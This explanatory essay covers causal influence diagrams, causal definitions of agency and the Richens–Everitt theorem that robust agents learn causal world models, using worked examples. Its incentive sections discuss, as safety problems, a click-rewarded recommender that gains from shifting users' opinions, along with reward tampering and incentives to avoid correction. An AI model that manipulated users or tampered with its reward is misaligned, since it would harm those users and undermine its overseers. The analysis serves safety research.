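# Google DeepMind safety researchers on whether robust agents must learn causal world models

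## Causal influence diagrams and the incentives of AI systems

A causal model describes which things cause which others, and with what probabilities. An ordinary statistical model predicts what an observer will see if nobody intervenes, while a causal model also predicts what will happen if somebody does. Researchers have long disagreed about whether an AI system needs a causal model to act well. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) of Google DeepMind proved that, for one class of tasks, a system that performs well under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. They stated the theorem using causal influence diagrams, which Tom Everitt and others had been developing since 2019 to work out what an AI system has an incentive to do.

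### The dispute over causal reasoning

The best-known advocate of causal models is Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who developed much of their mathematics. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) argued that machines will not reach human-level intelligence without causal models. He sorted questions into three levels. Questions of association are about what seeing one thing tells us about another, such as whether a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. Questions of intervention are about what happens if someone acts, for instance by doubling a price. Sales records alone are not enough to answer that question, because earlier price rises happened under different market conditions. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened otherwise, such as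 whether a headache would have gone away without aspirin. Pearl held that no amount of information from one level is enough to answer questions at a higher level. He concluded that a machine trained in one environment will often do badly when the environment changes, and that "the problem of robustness requires a causal model of the environment."

As evidence against the need for causal models, Richens and Everitt themselves point to recent AI systems that adapt to a wide range of tasks, although nobody built them to learn causal models or reason with them. These systems may rely on other inductive biases, which are features of a network's design or training that favour some solutions over others. In slides for a May 2024 talk, Richens and Everitt also listed two other reasons for doubt: causal models are hard to learn, and they seem more powerful than most tasks require.

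Pearl has since partly softened his position. When Mackenzie asked him about ChatGPT in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (2023), he answered that the restrictions between levels "do not hold anymore because the data is text", and text can contain what people already know about causes. He still denied that ChatGPT had a causal model of its own, since a user who had coached it through one problem would have to start again on another with the same structure. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) keeps the stricter view that any system that learns only from observational data, as nearly all language models do, is "provably restricted" to association. But the proof concerns records of variables, and a textbook sentence about what smoking does to the lungs is not such a record, so Pearl's concession seems sounder.

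Test scores haven't settled whether language models reason causally. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, examined a popular generator of yes-or-no causal questions on which current models regularly score above 90%. A random forest, a simple statistical classifier, reached 87% using superficial features of the questions. When the researchers deleted the causal graph and background conditions needed to solve the questions, five leading models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *ACED*, gave language models 15 experiments in which to diagnose and repair a failing simulated production system. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 43% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in fewer than 4%, though it had correctly answered 96% of a set of ready-made causal questions. Models may therefore score well without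 reasoning causally, or score poorly more because they keep poor records across a long investigation than because they lack a causal model. A theorem about what good performance implies offers another way to approach the question.

Ryan Carey of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and Tom Everitt of DeepMind founded the Causal Incentives Working Group in late 2020. Its members use causal models to study AI systems and their incentives, with the aim of making those systems safe and fair. They turned to causality because they worried that training can give a system incentives nobody intended, such as to avoid correction or to manipulate its users. *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, describes this worry.

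### Seeing, doing and the direction of an arrow

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clinic has 1,000 patients. Two hundred have a certain disease, and 160 of those have a fever. Of the 800 without the disease, 40 have a fever. A causal graph of the clinic has one node for each variable and an arrow from cause to effect, disease → fever. The arrows may not form a loop. A causal model adds to each node the probability of its values given its direct causes. Here, the disease has probability 0.2, and fever has probability 0.8 with the disease and 0.05 without it.

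Two hundred patients have a fever and 160 of them have the disease, so observing a fever raises the probability of disease from 20% to 80%. Now suppose that a vaccine gives every patient a fever. This is an intervention, a change from outside the system. It removes the arrow into fever, because the vaccine now determines who has one, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, so the probability of disease stays at 20%. In Pearl's notation, $P(\text{disease} \mid \text{fever}) = 0.8$ while $P(\text{disease} \mid do(\text{fever})) = 0.2$.

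The arrow could also run the other way, with fever causing the disease. In this second model, 200 patients have a fever, and the disease follows in 80% of them and in 5% of the patients without a fever. That again makes 160 patients with both, 40 with only a fever, 40 with only the disease and 760 with neither. The two models fit the records equally well, and no number of further records of the same sort would distinguish them. Yet in the second model the vaccination raises the rate of disease to 80%. Richens and Everitt make the same point about a label and the features a system uses to predict it. The direction of the arrow is generally not identifiable, which means that the observed probabilities don't determine it. Determining it takes further assumptions or data from interventions.

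The example now includes a system that reads the thermometer and makes a diagnosis, scoring 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score is its utility, and its policy is the rule it uses to make a decision from what it observes. The best policy is to diagnose the disease in every patient with a fever and nobody else. This policy is right for 920 out of 1,000 patients, so its expected utility is 0.92.

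The vaccination is a distributional shift, meaning that the probabilities in use differ from those in training. After it, the old policy diagnoses everyone. If disease causes fever, that is right for only 200 patients and scores 0.2, while diagnosing nobody would have scored 0.8. The difference of 0.6 is the policy's regret, the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy. If fever causes disease, the old policy scores 0.8 and no policy does better, so its regret is zero. Whether to drop the old policy depends entirely on the direction of the arrow, and the training records contain no information about that direction. The 2024 slides give a more realistic example, in which a medical assistant learns from people who take painkillers when they feel ill, and then meets a user who takes them all the time because a doctor prescribed them for recurring headaches.

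### Adding a decision and a goal

A causal graph alone doesn't represent an agent acting in its environment with a goal. By the 1980s, decision analysts had added this in influence diagrams, which they used to help people make decisions. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) instead used them to predict what a system will do if it is good at pursuing its objective.

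A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with three kinds of node. A decision node represents the agent's choice and has no probabilities attached, because the agent's policy supplies them. A utility node holds a numerical score for how well the agent meets its objective. All other nodes are chance nodes. Arrows into a decision node, called information links, show what the agent can observe when it decides. In the clinic example, disease and fever are chance nodes, an information link runs from fever to the diagnosis, and arrows run from both the disease and the diagnosis to the score.

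The researchers use such a diagram to derive incentives, which they define narrowly as features that all optimal policies for a task share. An incentive is therefore a property of the task, and it predicts a system's behaviour only to the extent that the system is competent. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that the 2019 definitions were too broad. Under those definitions, a chess program always had an incentive concerning its opponent's immediate resignation because it would benefit from one, even if no move could cause it. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) merged the two earlier papers in *Agent Incentives* and settled the narrower definitions.

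A variable has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to it, so that some intervention on the variable would change the decision. The first step of the graphical test is to delete useless information links. A link is useless if the observation, given the decision and the other observations, carries no further information about any utility the decision can affect. In one of the 2019 examples, a system recommends calorie intake from a user's step count and an estimate of walking distance. The estimate is computed from the step count, so its link is deleted. The second step is to check for a directed path, a chain of arrows all pointing forward, from the variable to the decision. If there is none, the variable has no response incentive under any probabilities assigned to that graph.

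Everitt and colleagues apply this to a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In their imaginary cohort, race affects which school a student attends and the school affects later grades, while gender has no effect on grades. The analysis therefore removes the link from gender to the prediction. It keeps the path race → high school → prediction, so the system can have an incentive to respond to race even though it never observes race. Where this incentive is present, every optimal predictor is *counterfactually unfair*, meaning that some applicants would have received a different prediction if their race had been different. Withholding the high school from the system removes the path but presumably makes the predictions less accurate. Some response incentives are desirable, since designers may well want a system to respond to its shutdown button.

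The second definition looks downstream of the decision. There is an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable $X$ if the agent's influence on $X$ matters to its utility. To make this exact, let $U_{X_d}$ be the utility that would result if $X$ took the value it would have had under some decision $d$, while the agent's actual decision went on affecting everything else. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy, in some situation $\mathrm{pa}_D$ that the agent may observe, there is a $d$ for which

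$$E[U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}_D] \neq E[U \mid \mathrm{pa}_D].$$

A simpler test than the definition is whether the graph has a directed path from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. Without one, either the decision cannot affect $X$ or $X$ cannot affect the utility, so giving $X$ the value it would have under another decision changes nothing. For the converse, Carey and colleagues construct a model in which each variable on the path copies the one before it, so that the utility equals the decision, 0 or 1, and all other variables are 0. The best decision is 1. If $X$ had taken the value it has under decision 0, the utility would have been 0, so the incentive is present in this model. Other models with the same graph may lack it. The test can therefore rule an incentive out, but finding a path is only a reason to investigate further.

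### The recommender that gains from changing its users

This group's recurring example is a system that picks posts for a user and is rewarded for clicks. It sees a model of the user's original opinions before choosing the posts. The posts influence the user's opinions, and both the posts and the influenced opinions affect the clicks. The path posts → influenced opinions → clicks passes the test, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on the influenced opinions. It admits none on the original opinions because no arrow leads to them from the posts, even though the system could benefit from changing them.

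To illustrate the definition with invented numbers, suppose users click on a political post 40% of the time if political posts have stirred them up and 30% of the time if they are calm. Apolitical posts leave users calm and get clicks 20% of the time. The optimal policy is to show political posts, for an expected reward of 0.4. If the system still showed a political post but the user had the opinions they would have had after apolitical content, the expected reward would fall to 0.3. The difference of 0.1 comes entirely from the change in the user's opinions. Carey and colleagues connect the case to a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said of a click-seeking algorithm that "it changes you in a way that makes you more predictable".

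The incentive requires one arrow from posts to the user's opinions and another from the influenced opinions to the reward. Designers can do little about the first. The redesign in the 2021 paper removes the second by rewarding the system for *predicted* clicks, which a separately trained model computes from the user's original preferences. The system still serves posts that the user would like, because these raise predicted clicks, but changing the user's opinions no longer increases its reward.

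The prediction has to be about the original user. If the click model learned from people who had already scrolled through a long feed, its training data would reflect the effect of changed opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if offered alone. Carey and colleagues add that removing an incentive on one variable means little if another variable acts as a proxy for it. The definition also ignores side effects. In the invented numbers, the redesigned system's expected reward is 0.3 for a political post and 0.2 for an apolitical one, so it keeps showing political posts and stirring people up, even though it gains nothing from stirring them up. A designer who wants the system to leave users' opinions alone would need more than this redesign.

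### Where the graph comes from

Researchers have since applied these diagrams and their extensions to other safety problems. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists examples including reward tampering, where a system alters its own reward function, and how to define deception and manipulation. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use the diagrams to state the problem of training an AI system to report honestly what it believes about things its developers cannot observe.

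All of this analysis starts from a finished graph. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls the method descriptive for that reason, since it takes a causal graph as given and derives the agent's incentives from it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that someone must already know the causal relationships. They thought this was less difficult than it sounds, because many of the arrows follow from the designers' own choices about what the system observes and what earns it reward. In the recommender example, designers choose the arrow from clicks to reward, but the analysis also depends on the arrow from posts to opinions, which is a fact about people. The graph also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, and it is poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time.

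If the graph is wrong, the incentives inferred from it are wrong too, and the tests don't detect the error. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) observed that modellers often assume the causal model "without much justification", and cleared up some earlier confusions caused by incorrect causal models of agents. Other critics doubted that anyone could obtain such models for realistic systems, and Richens and Everitt later offered their theorem as a reply.

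## A causal definition of an agent

Anyone who draws a causal influence diagram must decide which variables are decisions and which are utilities. This is obvious for a firm in an economics textbook, but often not for an AI system with several parts and several stages of training. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues proposed using experiments to identify them. They defined an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world.

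A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent under this definition, because it would probably change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Both do as well as possible in their present circumstances, so only their behaviour in other circumstances distinguishes them. For this reason, Kenton and colleagues rejected an earlier definition by Laurent Orseau and colleagues. That definition is based on how compactly a goal describes what a system actually does, so the rock could satisfy it.

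### The mouse and the cheese

The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy. With probability $p = 0.75$ it ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and otherwise on the left. The utility is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

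A mouse that chooses right can succeed in two ways. It may reach the right square and find the cheese there, which has probability 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675, or slip to the left and find the cheese there, which has probability 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025. Its chance of success is therefore 0.70. The same calculation for choosing left gives 0.30. In general, the advantage of right over left is

$$(2p-1)(2q-1),$$

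which here is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If someone moves the cheese so that $q = 0.1$, the advantage becomes −0.4 and the mouse should go left. Ice so slippery that $p = 0.25$ also reverses the best choice, and both changes together leave it as it was.

The mouse can only adapt to a change it is aware of. Kenton and colleagues suppose that the mouse plays many rounds and adjusts its policy only between them. If the cheese starts appearing mostly on the left, the mouse can learn this and change its policy. If somebody moves the cheese in a single round after the mouse has settled on a policy, the mouse can't adapt, and this doesn't count against its being an agent.

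### Mechanism nodes

An ordinary causal graph cannot represent a lasting change of this kind, because its nodes stand for the choice, the position and the cheese in one round. Kenton and colleagues therefore give every variable a second node, its *mechanism node*, which represents how the variable depends on its direct causes. In the mouse example, the mechanism $\tilde{X}$ of the position contains the slipperiness $p$, the mechanism $\tilde{U}$ of the utility contains the cheese probability $q$, and the mechanism $\tilde{D}$ of the decision is the mouse's policy.

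Arrows can also connect one mechanism to another. A lasting change to the ice or the cheese can change the mouse's policy, so the graph has the arrows $\tilde{X} \to \tilde{D}$ and $\tilde{U} \to \tilde{D}$. These arrows run from the consequences of the mouse's choice back to its rule for choosing, opposite to the ordinary arrows, which run from choice to position to cheese.

Many methods in machine learning assume that there are no such arrows. In the usual example, countries differ in how much high ground they have, but the physical law that makes high ground colder is the same everywhere. A pricing rule, by contrast, changes when customers start to respond differently to prices. Kenton and colleagues conclude that methods that assume independent mechanisms are unreliable for data that agents helped to produce, such as sociological data.

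An arrow into $\tilde{D}$ shows that the policy responds to something, but not whether the agent values that thing for its own sake or only as a means. To find out, an experimenter disconnects a variable from its effects and lets the agent know. For example, the experimenter could hand out cheese by lottery, regardless of where the mouse ends up. The mouse would then have no reason to adapt to the ice, which shows that it valued its position only as a way to get cheese. The cheese has no further effects in the graph to disconnect, so the mouse would still adapt to where the cheese is, which shows that it values cheese for its own sake.

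A second check tests whether the policy adapts because of the decision's effects. If the experimenter places the mouse in a square at random, the mouse's choice no longer affects anything, so the mouse should stop adapting to the location of the cheese. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow between mechanisms *terminal* when it passes both checks, as $\tilde{U} \to \tilde{D}$ does.

### Recovering decisions and utilities from experiments

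The procedure starts with a list of variables and their mechanisms but no arrows. For every pair, the experimenter holds everything else fixed, varies one member and draws an arrow if the other responds. The experimenter then runs the two checks on each arrow between mechanisms. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism and a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. All other variables are chance nodes. Decisions and utilities linked by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. For the mouse, this recovers the diagram in which the choice is a decision, the position is a chance node and the cheese is a utility.

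Kenton and colleagues proved that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. The most demanding is that every agent acts optimally in every situation, whatever the experimenter has changed. Agents must also break ties in a fixed way, so that they never switch policies without a reason. The experimenter must be able to make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way. Only decisions may have terminal arrows entering their mechanisms. Each agent's decisions must lead to its own utilities, and the resulting groups of decisions and utilities must not overlap between agents.

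The proof reuses the copying construction from the group's earlier incentive tests, in which the agent does best by choosing 1. Reversing the last step on the path from decision to utility makes 0 the best choice. An optimal agent switches to 0, which reveals the arrow, but an imperfect agent may not, so the proof needs a strong assumption. In practice, the procedure can find a decision under a weaker assumption, as long as some available change alters the best policy and the agent responds to it. However, it may then also report decisions that aren't there.

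### Corrections to two earlier diagrams

Kenton and colleagues tried the method on a recommender that Everitt and colleagues had redesigned. The recommender is rewarded for predicted clicks so that it has no incentive to change its users' opinions. They found that its diagram fits two different systems, depending on where the predictions come from.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that users click on 20% of apolitical posts. They click on 40% of political posts if such posts have stirred them up, and on 15% if they are calm. A click model fitted to the records of stirred-up users predicts 40% for political posts, so the system shows them. If political posts had left people calm, the records would have shown 15%, and the system would have learned to show apolitical posts instead. Its policy therefore depends on how the posts change people, and Kenton and colleagues treat this sort of adaptation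 as a sign of goal-directed influence. If the system instead used a click model of the original, calm user, the prediction would be 15% in both cases, and it would always show apolitical posts.

Judging by their text, Everitt and colleagues probably had the model of the original user in mind, but their diagram is the same for both systems. Adding mechanism nodes shows the difference. When the click model is fitted to past behaviour, an arrow runs from the mechanism of the influenced opinions to the mechanism of the predicted clicks, and another runs from there to the policy. Kenton and colleagues concluded that the graphical incentive tests are reliable only if no arrow enters the mechanism of any variable other than a decision. This is a substantial restriction, because fitting a model to past user data is common.

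The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano had raised another problem, about actor-critic systems, in private correspondence in 2019. These systems are common in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards. One component, the critic, predicts the reward for each available action. The other, the actor, picks the action with the highest prediction. The critic does best when its predictions are accurate, so if it predicts a reward of 5 for the chosen action and the actual reward is 4, its utility is $-(4-5)^2 = -1$. The actor's utility is the prediction itself, 5.

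Drawing this system with the critic as the only agent gives the wrong result about its incentives, though the choice seems reasonable because the actor merely follows the critic's advice. In that diagram, no directed path from the critic's predictions to the critic's utility passes through the state of the environment or the reward. The incentive test therefore implies that the system has no incentive to influence either of them, even though it is designed solely to obtain reward.

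Kenton and colleagues replied that the diagram is wrong because the actor is an agent too. In their analysis, the critic's policy responds to changes in how actions affect the state, since its predictions would otherwise become inaccurate. The actor's policy responds to these changes only through the critic's. The procedure therefore finds two decisions, each with its own utility. This explains the error but doesn't give the right answer, because the incentive test was made for a single agent, and Kenton and colleagues left a version for several agents to later work. They did show that a coarser diagram, with some variables omitted, contains one agent with the expected incentive to influence the state and the reward.

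The number of agents therefore depends on how finely the modeller describes the system. In the comments on the AI Alignment Forum summary he posted with colleagues, Zachary Kenton said he expected at least one agent to remain when the level of detail changes, though he had no proof.

The procedure can also miscount agents when its assumptions fail. In an assistance game, a person knows their own preferences, and a robot that can't observe those preferences tries to help by watching what the person does. Both have the same utility, which violates the assumption that agents' utilities are separate. The experiments still recover the arrows correctly, but the procedure assigns the person's and the robot's decisions to one agent. In another of the paper's examples, an agent's choice affects only somebody else's utility, and the procedure wrongly classifies that choice as a chance node. The assistance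 game is the more troubling case, since one would especially want to know who made which decision when a person works with a helpful AI system.

### Thermostats and frozen policies

Suppose somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat would still turn it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat by itself is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They say the same about most policies trained by reinforcement learning. The policy is frozen once training ends and won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects, but training in the changed environment would have produced a different policy. In their view, simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them.

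Ryan Carey, who had co-written the group's earlier papers on incentives, doubted in the forum discussion that this amounts to a full method for identifying agents. To apply it to a physical system, someone must first say what counts as a policy. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex does, and suspected that such questions have no objectively right answer. Everitt replied that a reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so its agency comes from evolution, just as the thermostat's comes from its designers. He wanted to develop a notion of "proper agents", which adapt without being redesigned, retrained or re-evolved. He also said that the work was mainly useful for clarifying concepts, and that it hardly mattered whether the algorithms were practical.

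Carey's question is pressing for language models because their parameters usually stay fixed after training, yet they change their behaviour in response to a prompt describing changed circumstances. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, treat adaptation as a matter of degree, varying in speed and effectiveness, and rate language models highly because people can teach them things in the prompt. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, base their definition of agency on that of Kenton and colleagues. They exclude thermostats but accept a language model's adjustment to its context as a form of adaptation. But if a model's policy is the complete rule that maps every possible prompt to a response, it is as fixed as any other trained policy.

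The choice of variables matters in the same way. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer and the correctness of its readings. When the graph contains all three, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the graph omits the blueprint, or the utility if it omits correctness. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any judgement about agency depends on prior choices about where the system ends, what causes its actions, what counts as a goal and what counts as adapting.

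Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. They instead propose a requirement on the system's internal workings, that its rules for processing information must change as a result of its own activity. A thermostat fails this requirement, and a frozen policy presumably does too. But the objection is less damaging to Kenton and colleagues than it sounds, because once a modeller has fixed the variables and the ways of changing them, experiments determine whether the system adapts. Two observers who make the same choices should therefore get the same answer.

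These experiments can show that a system adapts without showing how much it must know about the causes and effects in its environment to do so. The mouse can choose correctly if it knows only whether $p$ and $q$ are on the same side of one half. A system that faces many more kinds of change seems to need to know more. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, cites the theorem by Richens and Everitt and takes robust adaptation across a range of environments as a sign that a system has acquired a rich causal model of the world.

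## The theorem that robust agents learn causal models

The mouse copes with changes only to the ice and the cheese, whereas the theorem by Richens and Everitt covers agents that cope with changes to every variable that matters to their task. They presented the result at the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference, whose awards committee gave it one of eleven honourable mentions. Choi, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) explained in *ICLR 2024 Outstanding Paper Awards* that the committee valued the paper's progress towards a theory of how causal reasoning helps agents generalise.

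### The setting

The agent makes a single decision, perhaps after observing part of its environment, and receives a utility. The task is unmediated, meaning that the decision affects the utility directly and doesn't change anything else that affects it. Diagnosing a patient is unmediated in this sense, but driving a car isn't, because steering changes where the car is. Each variable has finitely many values, and the variables include every common cause, although the agent need not observe them all.

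The theorem requires that whoever studies the agent knows its utility function. Otherwise the agent's behaviour would be ambiguous, since many combinations of beliefs and goals lead to the same choices, as Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI Safety*. Somebody who carries an umbrella may expect rain, or may just hate getting wet. The theorem also requires that the best policy depends on the environment. If one decision were best whatever happened, an agent could make it every time without knowing anything about the environment.

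These changes are local interventions, which remap a variable's values without reference to any other variable. Examples are fixing a temperature at 20 degrees, adding 5 degrees to it, or swapping yes and no. Making $Y$ depend on $X$ is not a local intervention. If $Y$ already causes $X$, that change would create a loop, so nobody could safely specify it without knowing the graph that the theorem is supposed to recover. Richens and Everitt also allow mixtures, in which one of several interventions is chosen at random, and they let the observer hide some observations from the agent.

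The agent knows which intervention or mixture is in force, but it can't practise in the changed environment. Richens and Everitt compare this to a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't make random decisions to see how the patients fare.

### What the theorems state

Theorem 1 concerns an agent that has an optimal policy for every mixture of local interventions. For almost all environments, these policies identify the causal graph and the probabilities of all variables upstream of the utility, meaning those with a chain of arrows leading to it. That includes variables that matter only as clues for the decision. "Almost all" means that drawing the environment's probabilities and utilities at random from any smooth distribution would have zero chance of producing an exception. Exceptions require a coincidence,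 such as a variable that changes only the spread of another variable whose average alone affects the best decision.

Theorem 2 drops the assumption of optimality. If the agent's regret is at most $\delta$ under every mixture, its policies identify an approximate model $P'$ with

$$|P'(v_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i) - P(v_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i)| \leq \gamma(\delta),$$

where $v_i$ is a value of one variable and $\mathrm{pa}_i$ the values of its direct causes. The error bound $\gamma(\delta)$ is zero when $\delta$ is zero and grows in proportion to $\delta$ while $\delta$ is small. The recovered graph contains no false arrows, but it may omit weak ones. A doctor who reliably decides well after any such change of ward must therefore have a good approximation of how treatments affect diseases and how diseases affect symptoms.

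Theorem 3 is the converse, that a causal model is enough to work out an optimal policy under any of these changes. Researchers already knew this for exact models. If the model is slightly wrong, the regret is proportional to its error. The theorem holds for any utility that depends on the modelled variables, so an agent that handles every change in one task has the information it needs for other tasks with the same variables. Richens and Everitt suggest, more speculatively, that this could help explain how general competence arises from narrow training.

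### Reading a causal model off an agent's choices

The proof of Theorem 1 is a procedure for recovering the model. In an example with invented numbers, a garden has a sprinkler $X$, off (0) or on (1), and a lawn $Y$, dry (0) or wet (1). An agent bets on whether the lawn is wet without seeing it. Its decision $D$ earns a utility $U$ of 1 if $D = Y$ and 0 otherwise, so the graph is $X \to Y \to U$ with another arrow from $D$ to $U$. The lawn is dry with probability 0.8 if somebody turns the sprinkler off and 0.3 if somebody turns it on. An observer who doesn't know these numbers sees only the agent's bets.

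Under $do(X=0)$ the agent bets on dry, which reveals only that the probability of a dry lawn is above one half. To find the exact value, the observer mixes this intervention with one that makes the opposite bet correct. With probability $q$ a gardener turns the sprinkler off and leaves the lawn alone. Otherwise the gardener turns it off and hoses the lawn, which is $do(X=0, Y=1)$. The agent knows $q$ but not which of these happened. If the gardener left the lawn alone, betting on dry is better by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the gardener hosed it, betting on wet is better by 1. The bets are equally good when

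$$0.6q = 1 - q, \quad \text{so} \quad q = \frac{1}{1.6} = 0.625.$$

An optimal agent bets on wet below this value and on dry above it. The observer tries many values of $q$ to find where the agent switches. At the switch, the lawn must be dry with probability 0.5. It can be dry only if the gardener left it alone, so the observer divides 0.5 by 0.625 and recovers 0.8.

With the sprinkler on, the agent bets on wet, so the observer mixes $do(X=1)$ with $do(X=1, Y=0)$, in which a cover keeps the lawn dry. Betting on wet is better than betting on dry by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 without the cover and worse by 1 with it. The agent therefore switches its bet when the probability of no cover is 1/1.4, or about 0.714. Dividing 0.5 by this gives a probability of 0.7 for a wet lawn, and so 0.3 for a dry one. The probability of a dry lawn is 0.3 with the sprinkler on and 0.8 with it off, so $X$ causes $Y$. Since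 the graph has no loops, $Y$ does not cause $X$.

The observer still has to find how often the sprinkler is off when nobody interferes. If the true figure is 70%, the lawn is dry with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65. When the observer mixes no intervention with $do(Y=1)$, the agent's decision switches at about 0.769, from which the observer can calculate the 0.65. The observer then solves $0.8p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.65$ and gets $p = 0.7$. The general proof repeats this step up the graph, using what the observer has learned about variables close to the utility to measure those further away. For a variable that matters only as a clue, the observer hides the agent's other observations.

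### When the agent makes mistakes

An agent with a regret of up to 0.1 may switch too early or too late. With the sprinkler off, the expected utilities of the two bets differ by at most 0.1 when $q$ lies between 0.5625 and 0.6875, so the agent can switch anywhere in that range. The observer's estimate then lies between 0.73 and 0.89 (the true value is 0.8). With the sprinkler on, it lies between 0.22 and 0.36 (the true value is 0.3). The two ranges of estimates don't overlap, so the observer can still detect the arrow. If the sprinkler had changed the probability only from 0.8 to 0.75, the ranges would overlap and the observer might miss the arrow.

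Errors can also grow as they move up the graph. In the garden example, an error of 0.02 in the lawn's probability becomes an error of 0.04 in the sprinkler's, because it is divided by 0.5, the amount by which the sprinkler changes the lawn's probability. If the sprinkler changed that probability by only 0.05, the same error would become 0.4. So an error proportional to regret can still be large where a causal link is weak.

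*Proof Explained for Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* (2024) argues that the proof of Theorem 2 tacitly assumes more than the theorem states. The imperfect agent must not choose at random, its regret must be small after every possible observation, not just on average, and it must switch cleanly between decisions. These extra assumptions don't matter in the garden example. The agent observes nothing there, and the algorithm measures the share of all values of $q$ at which the agent bets on wet. That share stays between 0.5625 and 0.6875 however erratically the agent bets when $q$ is between those two numbers. It is less obvious that the extra assumptions are harmless when there are many possible decisions and observations.

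Richens and Everitt tested the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables and a causal arrow in a random direction. Their simulated agent chose at random whenever both decisions satisfied the regret bound. When the bound was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before any intervention, the procedure found the right direction in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers computed the agent's decisions from the true model, so the simulation measures how well the procedure tolerates mistakes and provides no evidence that any trained system contains a causal model.

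### What "learned" means

Richens and Everitt say that a robust agent "must have learned" a causal model. They mean that the agent's policy, including its response to each intervention, is "informationally equivalent" to the model, so anyone who has one can work out the other.

The theorem does not imply anything about how the agent makes its decisions. A program for the garden could store the numbers 0.625 and 0.714 and compare $q$ with whichever applied. It would bet perfectly in those two families of mixtures without containing a graph or doing any causal reasoning, yet an observer could recover 0.8 and 0.3 from its bets. Levine likewise stresses that the theorem leaves open how, or even whether, the agent represents the model internally.

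*An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* (2024) goes further and calls the term "world model" misleading, because it suggests a distinct part that the agent consults. The post compares the theorem to a classic result in economics. If a person's choices between gambles satisfy certain axioms, an economist can construct a utility function that fits them, but this doesn't show that the person calculates with one. The post also notes that the observer chooses the variables. One observer might question an agent about sodium intake and blood pressure, and another about dietary habits and cardiovascular risk. They would recover different graphs from the same agent, so neither graph could simply be the agent's own picture of the world.

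This criticism of the term seems right, but it doesn't affect the theorem. Finding out what is inside a system takes a different kind of experiment. Richens and Everitt cite one on a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside the network, and when they altered it, the predicted moves changed to match the altered board.

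### Does the theorem assume its conclusion?

The theorem assumes an agent that responds well to every local intervention. Since a causal model predicts the effects of interventions, this assumption may seem to include nearly everything the theorem proves.

Richens and Everitt reply that the observer sees only the agent's decision. If the agent had to predict every variable after every intervention, its answers would trivially amount to a causal model. But the agent in the garden only bets on dry or wet and never predicts what the sprinkler will do. Surprisingly, such bets determine the causal relationships between variables that neither the agent nor the observer can see.

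That is a good answer to the charge of circularity, but the result depends heavily on the mixtures. Without them, the agent's bets would reveal only whether each probability was above or below one half. If the lawn were dry with probability 0.8 with the sprinkler off and 0.6 with it on, the agent would bet on dry both times, and its bets would not reveal the sprinkler's effect. The agent must get the odds right for every mixture, and mixtures can give a variable any distribution. Few real tasks test an agent so finely. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would still have some causal knowledge, though less complete, but they did not prove this.

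The *Illustrated Summary* also objects that the theorem's agent receives a description of the intervention from outside its environment, whereas real agents must detect changes through their senses. One of the two researchers agreed in the comments that this was unnatural, but replied that adapting to an unknown change is strictly harder. An agent that could adapt to unknown changes could also adapt to known ones by ignoring the description, so the theorem covers that agent too.

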